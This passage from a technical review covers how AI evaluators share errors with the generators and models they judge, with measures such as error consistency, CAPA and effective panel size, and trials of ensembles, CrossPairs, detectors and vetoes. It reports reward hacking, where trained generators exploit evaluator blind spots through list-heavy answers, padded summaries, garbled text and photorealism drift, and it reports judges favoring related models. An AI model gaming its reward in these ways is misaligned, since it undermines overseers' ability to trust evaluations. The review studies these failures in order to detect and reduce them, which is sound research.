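In the example, the observed agreement is (48 + 88)/200 = 0.68 and the expected agreement is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, so κ is also 0.33. For two equally accurate models, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret this as the value that would result if one model copied the other's success or failure on a third of the items and was independent on the rest. This describes the strength of the association and does not mean that either model copies the other.

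Phi can reach 1 only if both models fail equally often. If the generator fails on 40% of prompts and the evaluator on 10%, phi is at most 0.41, even when the generator fails on every prompt the evaluator fails on. Error consistency has a similar limit, so Klein and colleagues advise comparing models of similar accuracy. A low value for a weak generator and a strong evaluator is therefore poor evidence of independence.

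Two hundred prompts also leave considerable uncertainty. The 95% interval for the example runs from about 0.20 to 0.47, and Klein and colleagues found intervals about 0.2 wide even with 400 trials. They compute such intervals by bootstrapping, repeatedly drawing the same number of items at random with replacement and recalculating the measure each time.

### Adjusting for accuracy

Raw agreement makes accurate models seem more similar than they are. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of items, compared with 50% for two models that are each right half the time. Error consistency corrects for this, but it counts any two wrong answers as agreement, even if one evaluator counts four apples and the other counts seven. It also doesn't account for how confident the models were.

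Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement) to address both problems. For multiple-choice questions, let p₁(o) and p₂(o) be the probabilities that the two models give to option o. The observed agreement is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over the questions in the test set D:

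$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

The expected agreement uses p̄₁ and p̄₂, the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer. It assumes that independent models spread the rest evenly over the wrong answers. If every question has n options,

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{n-1}$$

CAPA then combines the two in the same way as error consistency, as (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp).

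Suppose two evaluators each choose one of four possible counts for 200 pictures, with the same pattern of right and wrong answers as in the table. Expected agreement is 0.36 + 0.16/3 = 0.413. If their answers match on 16 of the 48 pictures that both get wrong, as chance would predict, observed agreement is (88 + 16)/200 = 0.52 and CAPA is 0.18. If their answers match on all 48, CAPA is 0.45. Error consistency is 0.33 in both cases.

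CAPA reduces to error consistency when models only accept or reject and give no probabilities. It improves most on error consistency when evaluators output a count or a position. A generator doesn't choose from a list, but people can count the objects it drew and check whether its mistakes resemble an evaluator's.

### Adjusting for difficulty

CAPA accounts for each model's average accuracy but not for the difficulty of individual items. Suppose half of the 200 prompts are easy and half are hard. Each model fails on 12% of the easy prompts and 68% of the hard ones, independently of the other within each half. Both models will fail on one or two easy prompts and about 46 hard ones, or about 48 in total. Phi over all 200 prompts is again 0.33, although it is zero within each half. The original table could therefore come from two models whose failures are linked only by prompt difficulty.

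Prompts that test a single skill also vary in difficulty. Kamath and colleagues found that VLMs count small numbers better than large ones and handle "on" and "under" better than "left" and "right". *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) notes that VLMs make more counting errors on images with many objects, which also tend to be more cluttered. Researchers should therefore calculate phi within narrow groups, such as prompts for two to four objects, as well as within the whole counting category.

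Pooling several generators causes a similar problem. In *TIQA* (2026), people rated the overall quality of 1,500 generated pictures and the quality of the text in them. The rank correlation between the two ratings was 0.98 across the averages for ten generators, but it averaged 0.51 among pictures by the same generator for the same prompt. The study measured quality rather than errors, but pooling can raise phi in the same way, because some generators do worse on everything.

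A poor measure of prompt difficulty can hide the effect researchers want to find. If they call a prompt hard because CLIP-based models fail on it, comparing only equally hard prompts hides much of the blind spot those models share. Measuring how hard people find a prompt avoids this problem, but it cannot account for prompts that are hard only for models, such as "no hat". The failure rate of several models with unrelated encoders is probably the best measure for this purpose.

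### How many evaluators a panel is worth

The same correlation determines how much a developer gains by averaging several evaluators. Suppose J evaluators have errors e₁ to e_J, each with variance σ², and the average correlation between pairs is ρ. The variance of the average error contains J variances and J(J − 1) covariances:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2} = \frac{\sigma^2\,[1+(J-1)\rho]}{J}$$

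With fully independent evaluators, the variance would be σ² divided by their number. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of evaluators:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

This equals J when ρ = 0 and 1 when ρ = 1. As J grows with ρ fixed, it approaches 1/ρ, so adding evaluators of the same kind soon stops helping.

Several 2026 studies applied this formula to panels of language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had 100 human labels, and the majority label counted as right. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, choose the better of two answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations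 to check labels for online shopping data.

| Panel | Judges | Mean error correlation | Effective number | Limit (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine models | 9 | 0.391 | 2.18 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open-weight models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

For the nine judges, the calculation is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.128 = 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%.

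How difficult people find the items explains little of this correlation. Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, which keeps the effect of human difficulty but breaks other links between judges, and the mean phi fell to 0.060. Hossain and colleagues instead used the open-weight judges to measure difficulty. Adjusting for it left the correlation among frontier judges almost unchanged on one dataset and lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 on another.

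Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the pairs from the same company had correlations of about 0.44, and pairs from different companies averaged 0.39. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between two models from different companies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *SynthAVE* found a larger gap, 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, but its configurations also varied the prompt, so some pairs within a family may have used the same model.

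The effective number describes the variance of an average error, so a panel with a higher effective number is not necessarily more accurate. The three frontier judges of Hossain and colleagues were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, and their majority vote was right on 93.3% of items. A mixed panel of 11 was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges but was right on only 91.5%. Majority votes can also become less reliable while the average correlation falls, if a small group of judges starts to make the same mistakes.

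The number also depends on what counts as an error. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that their 32 judges were worth about two votes when each answer was either right or wrong. When the panel had to reproduce the proportions in which people chose each label, it was worth between 2.3 and 3.8 human labels, depending on the task. The formula also can't detect a constant error, such as every evaluator adding the same amount to every score, because a constant error doesn't change the correlation between evaluators.

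### Judges that inflate related models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined what happens when one model's answers replace the answer key. They used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, with 349 models on one and 71 on the other. A model then gets credit whenever it agrees with the judge, so its judged accuracy differs from its true accuracy by

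$$P(\text{both wrong, same answer}) - P(\text{model right, judge wrong})$$

The first term is the credit a model gets for errors it shares with the judge, and the second is the credit it loses where the judge is mistaken. Judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company or with the same architecture, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

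Related models share more errors than unrelated ones. On the larger leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% expected by chance. After adjusting for accuracy and other features, this rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture. But accurate models also shared many errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

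In a setting closer to ordinary judging, Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. They used CAPA to measure each model's similarity to the judge on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges gave higher scores to more similar models even after adjustment for accuracy, with partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions (51% against 41%). The researchers caution that the association does not prove that similarity causes the higher scores.

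For images, the general risk is the same, since an evaluator raises a generator's score whenever it misses a mistake, but the size of the effect may be very different. In these text studies, the model and the judge answer the same question from their own knowledge. When an image generator is asked for five apples and draws six, perhaps because its text encoder represented "five" only weakly, the evaluator has to count the apples in a finished picture. It may count them correctly even if it would have made the same mistake as a generator. Conversely, the mistake can go undetected if the generator has a poor text encoder and the evaluator has an unrelated, poor image encoder. A similarity score based on answers to text questions would miss both possibilities.

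Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, studied judges of image captions, which are somewhat closer to this case. They used 1.29 million scores for captions from 12 VLMs to separate a judge's preferences from caption quality. Judges tended to favor their own captions, and models in certain families favored each other's. Koyama and colleagues suggest that overlapping training data and reused connectors, the parts that link image encoders to language models, may be responsible. But captions are text, so a judge may favor a familiar writing style that has no counterpart in a generated picture.

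Evidence of favoritism toward generated pictures is sparse, and the most direct is still the reversed rankings that Rambhatla and Misra found with two CLIP models. *IGenBench* (2026) checked whether Gemini-2.5-Pro favored Google's infographic generators and concluded that it did not, because it gave them lower scores than judges from OpenAI and Zhipu AI did. But Gemini also gave lower scores to other companies' generators. It gave GPT-Image-1.5 0.47, for example, while the other two judges gave it 0.57 and 0.52. A judge that gives low scores overall can still favor related generators, so the test should compare how the gaps between judges' scores vary across generators.

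### Why agreement cannot reveal a common error

Researchers often defend an evaluator by showing that other evaluators agree with it. *IGenBench* reports that its three judges ranked ten generators almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.95. This agreement is good evidence against a bias peculiar to one judge, but it does not rule out an error that all three make.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can exclude it. As in the analysis of best-of-K selection, split evaluator j's score for a picture into quality, offset and error:

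$$r_j = q + b_j + e_j$$

The error again averages zero over the generator's pictures. Now choose any quantity h that varies from picture to picture and also averages zero. Add h to the quality and subtract it from every evaluator's error:

$$r_j = (q+h) + b_j + (e_j-h)$$

The two h terms cancel, so every score stays the same, as does any statistic calculated from the scores, including the evaluators' disagreement. The new errors still average zero, so they satisfy the same assumptions as before. But the common error has changed by h, which could be anything, so we cannot tell from the scores which version is true.

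Two evaluators and two pictures are enough to show this, with all offsets set to zero.

| | Picture X | Picture Y |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1's score | 6 | 8 |
| Evaluator 2's score | 5 | 9 |
| True quality if the evaluators are nearly right | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| Their errors in that case | +0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, +0.5 |
| True quality if they share a large error | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| Their errors in that case | −2.5, −3.5 | +2.5, +3.5 |

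Both evaluators rank Y higher. Selecting Y is correct if they are nearly right and wrong if they share a large error. Adding more evaluators that also rank Y higher would not distinguish these cases, because they could all share the same error, so someone has to look at the pictures.

### Anchors and their own errors

An anchor is a source of truth outside the tested evaluators, such as human labels or an exact check. It removes the ambiguity by fixing q, but only if it is accurate. Suppose the anchor reports q + η instead of q, where η is its own error. Once the offsets are removed, evaluator j's measured error is e_j − η. The anchor's mistake therefore appears in every evaluator's measured error at once. If η is unrelated to the evaluators' errors, the measured covariance between evaluators j and k is

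$$\mathrm{Cov}(e_j-\eta,\;e_k-\eta) = \mathrm{Cov}(e_j,e_k) + \mathrm{Var}(\eta)$$

The anchor's error enters every evaluator's measured error, so it is indistinguishable from error the evaluators share. Suppose nine evaluators have independent errors of variance 1, and the anchor's error has variance 0.5. Each measured error then has variance 1.5 and each pair has covariance 0.5, so the measured correlation is 0.33. With that correlation, the formula for the effective number of evaluators gives 2.5 instead of nine.

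This result is close to the figures for the language-model panels, but label noise probably explains only a small part of those figures. Kohli still found an effective number of only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of the human labels agreed. When Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of their labels at random, the mean correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language-model judges with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for permitted answers and writes no text. When Jev was confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. On graded criteria, the judges also agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch note that noisy labels, or a shared tendency to grade more strictly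 than people, could produce this second pattern.

If the anchor, the reference against which errors are measured, resembles the evaluators, it hides their common error. Suppose each evaluator's error consists of a shared part and an independent part, and the anchor makes exactly the shared error. Subtracting the anchor leaves only the independent parts, so the measured correlation is zero. A developer who checks Qwen-based evaluators against labels from another Qwen model could therefore wrongly conclude that their errors are independent.

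Afrin and Shihab propose a correction for unrelated noise that uses two anchors, with errors η₁ and η₂. Researchers measure evaluator j's error against the first anchor and evaluator k's error against the second. The covariance then expands to

$$\mathrm{Cov}(e_j-\eta_1,\,e_k-\eta_2) = \mathrm{Cov}(e_j,e_k)-\mathrm{Cov}(e_j,\eta_2)-\mathrm{Cov}(\eta_1,e_k)+\mathrm{Cov}(\eta_1,\eta_2)$$

If the anchors' errors are unrelated to the evaluators' errors and to each other, the last three terms are zero and only the true covariance remains. Both anchors can be noisy, as long as they are noisy for different reasons. The correction recovered the true value almost exactly in simulations that met these conditions.

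These conditions are hard to meet with real data. Afrin and Shihab compared two learned anchors from different model families. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one anchor was a poor guide to quality on the latter. They consider the method most credible when the anchors work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate judge. For pictures, one group of people could count the apples while another marked each apple for a program to count. Both groups could still miss an apple hidden behind the bowl, which would make their errors related.

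The correction also suits graded scores better than yes-or-no labels. A yes-or-no label can only be too low when the picture is right and too high when it is wrong, and the same is true of an evaluator's accept-or-reject verdict. The errors of the anchor and the evaluator therefore both depend on whether the picture is right, so they are correlated even if neither influences the other. With yes-or-no labels, it is usually simpler to collect several human labels per picture and have experts settle disagreements.

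### A two-by-two test for images

The training experiment outlined earlier, with two generators and two rewards built on encoders A and B, has a simpler version that needs no training. Each generator produces images for the same prompts, people label every image, and evaluators A and B score them all.

Let m_AB be the miss rate of evaluator B on the wrong pictures from generator A, and define m_AA, m_BA and m_BB the same way. The table gives invented values.

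| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Generator B | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Evaluator A misses more than evaluator B on both generators' pictures, so it is probably the weaker evaluator. On generator B's pictures, where evaluator A has no shared encoder to blame, the gap is 5 percentage points. On generator A's pictures it is 15 points. The interaction is the difference between these gaps:

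$$(m_{AA}-m_{AB})-(m_{BA}-m_{BB}) = (0.40-0.25)-(0.30-0.25) = 0.10$$

If a matching encoder adds the same amount s to both matched miss rates, the interaction equals 2s, so sharing an encoder raises each matched miss rate by 5 points here. Comparing only the two evaluators on generator A's pictures would have given an estimate of 15 points. As in the training experiment, general differences between the evaluators or between the generators cancel out, but some differences in difficulty may remain. If generator A's mistakes are subtler and evaluator A is particularly bad at catching subtle mistakes, the interaction can be positive without a shared blind spot. Researchers should therefore compare similar mistakes, such as counts that are off by one.

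The miss rate also depends on each evaluator's threshold for accepting a picture as right. CLIPScore has no natural threshold, so researchers should use separate labeled pictures to set one, for example so that each evaluator accepts 90% of right pictures, and apply it to both generators. They should then calculate the same interaction for the right pictures in the test. If a matching encoder raises the acceptance rate equally for right and wrong pictures, the evaluator favors the generator's pictures in general, as Rambhatla and Misra's reversal might suggest. A shared blind spot should mainly raise the acceptance rate for wrong pictures.

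Independence has to be measured separately for counts, spatial relations and negation. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) compared evaluators' scores with human scores and found that the best evaluator depended on the category. For example, VQAScore did best on two-dimensional spatial relations and TIFA did best on numbers. HPS came second on spatial relations, which is surprising because HPSv2 does little better than guessing when choosing between two captions that name the same objects. Human scores may partly reflect whether both objects appear at all, so labels for this test should record the specific error to avoid counting a missing object as a wrong position.

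Testing each category separately requires many pictures. If the true miss rates are those in the table, detecting the interaction with 80% probability takes about 650 wrong pictures per generator in each category. This assumes the four miss rates vary independently, and the number falls somewhat if the two evaluators tend to miss the same pictures. With 200 wrong pictures per generator, the 95% interval would extend about 13 points either side of the estimate, which is larger than the effect.

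Researchers should repeat the test after training each generator against each evaluator and labeling new pictures. If all four miss rates rise equally, the generators are exploiting their evaluators whether or not they share an encoder. If the interaction grows, sharing an encoder makes the exploitation worse.

The miss rate can also rise when training has done no harm. Suppose an evaluator misses 40 of 100 wrong pictures, and training eliminates 30 of the 60 it would have caught. The miss rate rises from 40% to 57% (40 of 70), although the number of missed pictures is still 40. Reports should therefore include both the miss rate and the share of all pictures that are wrong but accepted.

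*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) follows parts of this procedure. It scores its trained generators with the benchmark's official judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, and with InternVL3.5-38B, which answers the same detailed questions. A second judge from another family can expose training that exploits the first. The paper also deliberately biased some critics, the models that guide training, toward features such as sunset light. With two comparison methods, the bias appeared in between 52.3% and 99.9% of test pictures. Planting a bias is useful because researchers know exactly what to look for.

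*IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of stereotypes in generated pictures, recommends keeping the settings the same for every run, using at least one outside judge, and reporting how often a generator refuses to draw. Refusals also matter here, because a generator that declines difficult prompts leaves fewer mistakes for the evaluator to miss. The benchmark treats human ratings as optional, but they are essential when testing for errors that the generator and evaluator share.

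### What internal similarity can add

Researchers could also compare encoders directly by measuring how similarly they arrange the same pictures or captions in vector space. Goel and colleagues call this representational similarity, as opposed to functional similarity, which compares models' outputs. Measuring it requires access to a model's internal values, which companies seldom provide for commercial systems.

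Similarities between encoders' internal representations can help researchers choose what to test. If each of two encoders gives "five apples" and "six apples" nearly the same vector, counting is an obvious category to test. Comparing an evaluator's encoder before and after fine-tuning can also show whether its representations have changed.

An overall similarity score between two encoders cannot show that two models make the same errors. The score averages over everything the vectors represent, and the difference between five and six objects may be a very small part of that. Two encoders could therefore look almost identical even if only one of them captures the number of objects. The layers after the encoder also affect which errors a model makes. In Su and colleagues' experiment, preference training made a reward model worse at judging spatial relations while its vision encoder stayed frozen,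 so identical image vectors led to different errors.

Encoders that produce different vectors are not necessarily independent. BLIP and CLIP, for example, have separate weights but are both weak on spatial relations. A link between an encoder's internal values and a model's errors can also be misleading. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* trained detectors to predict a VLM's counting errors from its vision encoder, and many of them scored well. The paper attributes this mostly to crowded scenes, which change the encoder's values and also cause more errors, so the detectors had probably learned to recognize crowding.

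## Trials of more independent evaluators

Developers have tried to reduce shared errors by averaging several evaluators, changing an evaluator's training data and adding tools that work differently. Most of these trials improved the outputs. None measured whether the evaluator's errors became less correlated with the generator's, so the evidence about independence is indirect.

### Averaging several evaluators

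The most controlled trial of averaging concerns language models, not image generators. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of the text model T5 from scratch. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and the text each one sampled from a shared collection. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times to judge outputs, again changing only the seed. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size.

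The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out examples similar to their training data, but differences appeared when they were used to select outputs. In one test, a model chose the best of 64 summaries of a Reddit post, and the others scored its choice. By the first model's own scores, this raised the average from 0.67 to 2.88. Models with the same pretraining gave its choices 2.63 on average, which removes about 11% of the apparent gain. Models with different pretraining gave them 2.35, which removes about 24%.

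A second evaluator with the same pretraining revealed slightly less than half as much overstatement as a separately pretrained one. This is good evidence that shared weights matter in themselves, because the design, task and data source were the same throughout. But the evidence concerns two text evaluators, not a generator and its evaluator.

Eisenstein and colleagues then averaged the scores of five reward models at a time. The table shows how often a larger T5 reward model scored the selected output above one from the original model.

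| Evaluator used for selection | Summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, same pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The larger T5 had been trained on the same preference data as the models it evaluated, so its errors could match theirs. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those data. Averaging also scored better under PaLM 2, although the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on dialogue. In reinforcement learning, PaLM 2's scores showed more reward hacking than the larger T5's had.

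Some failures persisted even when the reward was averaged over five reward models with different pretraining seeds. Dialogue models trained on this average wrote about half of their answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. All five reward models gave these patterns high scores, so the average was also high.

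The equivalent for images would be to train CLIP five times on the same captions. Averaging the results would reduce errors specific to one training run. But all five models would have learned from captions that rarely mention absent objects, so they would probably all still handle negation poorly.

Afrin and Shihab tested averaging in August 2026, also on language models. Five judges scored 32 candidate answers to each school mathematics problem, and the researchers compared every possible panel of one to five judges. With all five, the selected answer was right only slightly more often than with a single judge, by 2.8 percentage points on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), but the overstatement of its score fell by 0.107 (interval 0.080 to 0.139).

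Only about 3% of the generator's answers were right. Selecting answers by the plain mean of five judges' scores found a right answer for 12 of the 120 test problems, whereas a perfect selector would have found one for 44. Other ways of combining the scores included taking the lowest, penalizing disagreement and choosing weights to cancel correlated errors. None reliably beat the plain mean, and the best found only one more right answer. With only 120 problems, the test could have missed a modest advantage.

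### One picture and two prompts

Su and colleagues changed what the reward model learns from. In November 2026 they introduced CrossPairs, which combine one picture x with a true prompt c₊ and a false prompt c₋. Training minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,c_+)-r(x,c_-)\big)$$

This is the usual loss for human preferences with picture and prompt swapped. As in their fixed-image tests, rewarding good lighting does not help the model.

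The pairs came from existing datasets and needed no new human labels. For counts, the false prompt changed the true number by one. For spatial relations, it replaced the relation with its opposite, such as "right" for "left", and for colors, it swapped the colors of two objects. The researchers mixed 37,444 of these pairs with 119,765 human preference pairs. None of the datasets targets negation, so the results that follow provide little evidence about it.

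The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-2B before training, after training on preferences alone, and after training on the mixture.

| Test | Before training | Preferences only | With CrossPairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences (ImageRewardDB) | 55.3% | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| Average of eight fixed-image tests | 85.4% | 78.4% | 85.3% |
| WhatsUp (position) | 91.2% | 73.2% | 92.2% |
| CV-Relation (position) | 87.3% | 78.9% | 74.5% |
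| CV-Count | 60.4% | 59.0% | 71.7% |
| CountBench | 82.8% | 82.9% | 90.2% |

CrossPairs restored most of what the model had lost in preference training and made it better at counting than before, without making it worse at predicting preferences. The exception is CV-Relation, where the model did worse than with preferences alone. Because scores on two tests of position moved in opposite directions, the training probably taught some spatial relations better than others.

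These tests have the same format as the training pairs, which could inflate the method's scores. MJ-Bench avoids this problem by showing two generated pictures for one prompt, with human labels for which picture fits better. CrossPairs raised accuracy there from 66.1% to 75.0% on counting and from 67.1% to 75.0% on spatial relations. If a generator's own pictures were as easy to compare as those in MJ-Bench, the expected advantage of a picture with the right count, which is 2p − 1 in groups of two for accuracy p, would rise from 0.32 to 0.50.

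The gains carried over to generated images. When the new reward model selected from 50 candidates per prompt, SD-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion, scored 64.5% on GenEval, and FLUX.1-schnell scored 78.1%. These scores were 2.1 and 2.4 percentage points higher, respectively, than those with the runner-up reward model. Su and colleagues report average improvements of 4.0% for best-of-K selection and 5.5% for reinforcement learning. The 4.0% is close to the new model's average lead, in percentage points, over the seven other reward models.

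Leaving out CrossPairs made only a small difference to selection but a large one to training. When Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on the preference-only reward, its GenEval score fell from about 46% after 10 iterations to about 39% after 50. With CrossPairs it rose to 61.5%. A reward model that looks adequate for selection can therefore be a bad one to train on. The researchers deliberately used settings that gave poor pictures at the start, so a generator running at full quality might gain less.

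The content of the added data mattered more than its format. Su and colleagues also trained the model on the same material in the form of ordinary questions and answers, alongside the preference pairs. Selection from 50 candidates then reached 63.4% and 76.9%, only about a percentage point below the results with CrossPairs.

### Whether GenEval is independent of the reward

*GenEval* (2023) checks pictures by using Mask2Former to find and outline objects and CLIP to classify their colors. Neither model shares weights with Qwen3-2B. The baselines Su and colleagues used, PickScore, HPSv2 and plain CLIP, are related to the color classifier. Any bias from shared weights would have helped those baselines, so it cannot explain why CrossPairs came out ahead. It might have contributed to CLIP's second place on FLUX.1-schnell, but this cannot be determined from an overall score.

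Shared data creates a looser connection. Mask2Former learned to find objects in COCO photographs, and one of the five CrossPairs datasets also uses them. The reward model and the benchmark may therefore both do best on the same everyday objects in familiar arrangements.

A more serious concern is that both can overlook the same flaws. For "a photo of four stop signs", only the generator trained with CrossPairs drew the right number, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that the picture contained distortions. A detector will accept distorted signs as long as it recognizes four of them. GenEval also disagreed with people on about 17% of pictures, which is a lot compared with a lead of two points. These errors only shrink the measured lead if they affect every reward model's pictures equally, but they could exaggerate it if one reward model favors objects that are unusually easy to detect.

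Two other results make it less likely that the high GenEval score of the generator trained with CrossPairs is only a quirk of that benchmark. The generator also had the highest average score on T2I-CompBench, which uses a different detector, UniDet, for counts and positions. The second result comes from MJ-Bench, which uses human labels but tests the reward model, not the generator trained on it. Having people count the objects in the generator's pictures would be a more direct test.

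### Object detectors and question-answering checks

Some evaluators use an object detector and explicit rules instead of comparing vectors. To check "five apples", a program counts the apples the detector finds, and to check "left of", it compares the objects' positions. The program takes the number or relation from a written specification, so an encoder that gives "five" and "six" similar vectors cannot cause it to confuse them. Its mistakes come from the detector and the rules.

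Elfatairy and colleagues built such a checker for *NegT2IBench*. RF-DETR-XL, a detector, finds the objects, and SAM, which traces outlines, refines the measurements of area, spacing and depth. No language model takes part in the verdict. But the researchers used the same 140 labeled pictures to choose the cutoffs and to compare eight versions of the checker. They had also picked pictures on which people clearly agreed. The checker is likely to agree with people less often on new or ambiguous pictures.

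Detectors fail when objects overlap, look unusual or fall outside the categories they were trained to detect. The effect of a missed object depends on the prompt. If a detector misses a hat in a picture, it wrongly rejects the picture for "a man wearing a hat" and wrongly accepts it for "a man not wearing a hat". A detector that rarely accepts wrong pictures in ordinary tests can therefore do so often when prompts contain negation. Detectors can also accept distorted objects, as Grounding DINO did.

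Question-answering checks cover a wider range of prompts. In *TIFA* (2023), a language model turns each prompt into simple questions, and a visual question-answering model answers them from the picture. The benchmark contains 4,000 prompts and 25,000 questions. A developer can swap in an answering model unrelated to the generator.

Replacing the judge does not fix bad questions. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* used judges from two families, but both answered the same questions. If no question covers the number of apples, both judges will accept the wrong number.

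*DynEval* (2026) shows examples in which GenEval fails because of its detector and TIFA gives inaccurate scores. Another evaluator, EvalMuse, was trained on 40,000 human ratings but still had trouble with negation and counting. These cases come from the developers of a competing evaluator and do not show how common such failures are. They do suggest that human ratings help with counting only if the examples and instructions given to raters make counting matter to the rating.

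### A reward for undistorted objects

ArtifactReward, from Hong, Kao and colleagues, checks for a flaw that their other rewards largely ignored. It asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture contains unrealistic flaws and uses the probability of "no" as the score:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

The researchers changed the model's instruction but not its weights. They started with a one-sentence question and about 200 labeled pictures. An automatic procedure found the pictures the model got wrong, proposed new wordings and kept those that worked best. The final instruction is to look for things such as blending errors and odd object placement, and to disregard intentional surrealism.

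ArtifactReward scored the clean picture higher in 161 of the 202 test pairs, with two ties, for an accuracy of 80%. The best of the eight other evaluators reached 68%. The test pairs may include pictures that were used to write the instruction, so accuracy on new pictures could be lower.

Hong, Kao and colleagues found that adding ArtifactReward to the training reward improved realism in every combination they tried. For the seven-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, the realism score assigned by GPT-4o rose from 0.475 to 0.661 when ArtifactReward was added to HPS, and from 0.517 to 0.630 when it was added to Grounding DINO. GPT-4o and the Qwen reward belong to different model families, so they are less likely to share an error. The aesthetic score fell from 0.653 to 0.582 in the HPS run. The researchers attribute such losses to less exaggerated color.

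ArtifactReward and Qwen-Image both use Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so ArtifactReward is not inherently more independent than CLIP. It was useful in these trials because it scored visual flaws, which the other rewards left out. But it scores the image without the prompt, so a flawless picture of six apples can get full marks when the user asked for five.

### Rubrics and vetoes

In October 2026, Ban and colleagues combined a preference model with rubric rewards, which score a picture against a written checklist. Gemini 3 Pro turned 10,000 training prompts into 182,000 yes-or-no questions about what the picture should contain. A later Gemini model wrote another 26,000 about what it should leave out. Qwen3.6-27B answered the questions during training, and the share of "yes" answers became the reward.

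Questions about unwanted content counted only when the prompt called for strict adherence. For example, flowers would be acceptable in an Impressionist picture of a country road but not on a plain white background. When these questions counted for every prompt, the generator also removed harmless details.

They then examined 205 failures of the trained generator and found two recurring exploits, garbled text and a drift toward photorealism. They wrote a detector for each. If z is the normalized preference score, and v is 1 when a detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise, the new score is

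$$z' = z - v\max(z,0)$$

The veto would lower a garbled picture's preference score of 1.5 to 0 but leave a score of −0.5 unchanged. It adds nothing to a clean picture's score, so the generator cannot gain extra reward by optimizing for the detector. When the researchers added the detectors' scores to the reward instead, the generator beat the original FLUX.2-dev in 52.6% of comparisons, against 63.5% with the veto.

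The table shows how often each trained version of FLUX.2-dev beat the original, according to two automatic judges.

| Reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Requested content only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preferences and requested content | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Unwanted content added | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| Vetoes added | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Weights of the last two versions averaged | 66.0% | 57.2% |

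The questions about unwanted content raised the score by 5.3 points when Gemini was the evaluator and by 0.4 when GPT-5.4 was. Chance explains this gap better than a bias in Gemini toward the checklists, which Gemini models wrote. The pattern reversed when the researchers used PickScore as the preference model, with gains of 0.4 points under Gemini and 7.4 under GPT-5.4, and each result comes from a single training run.

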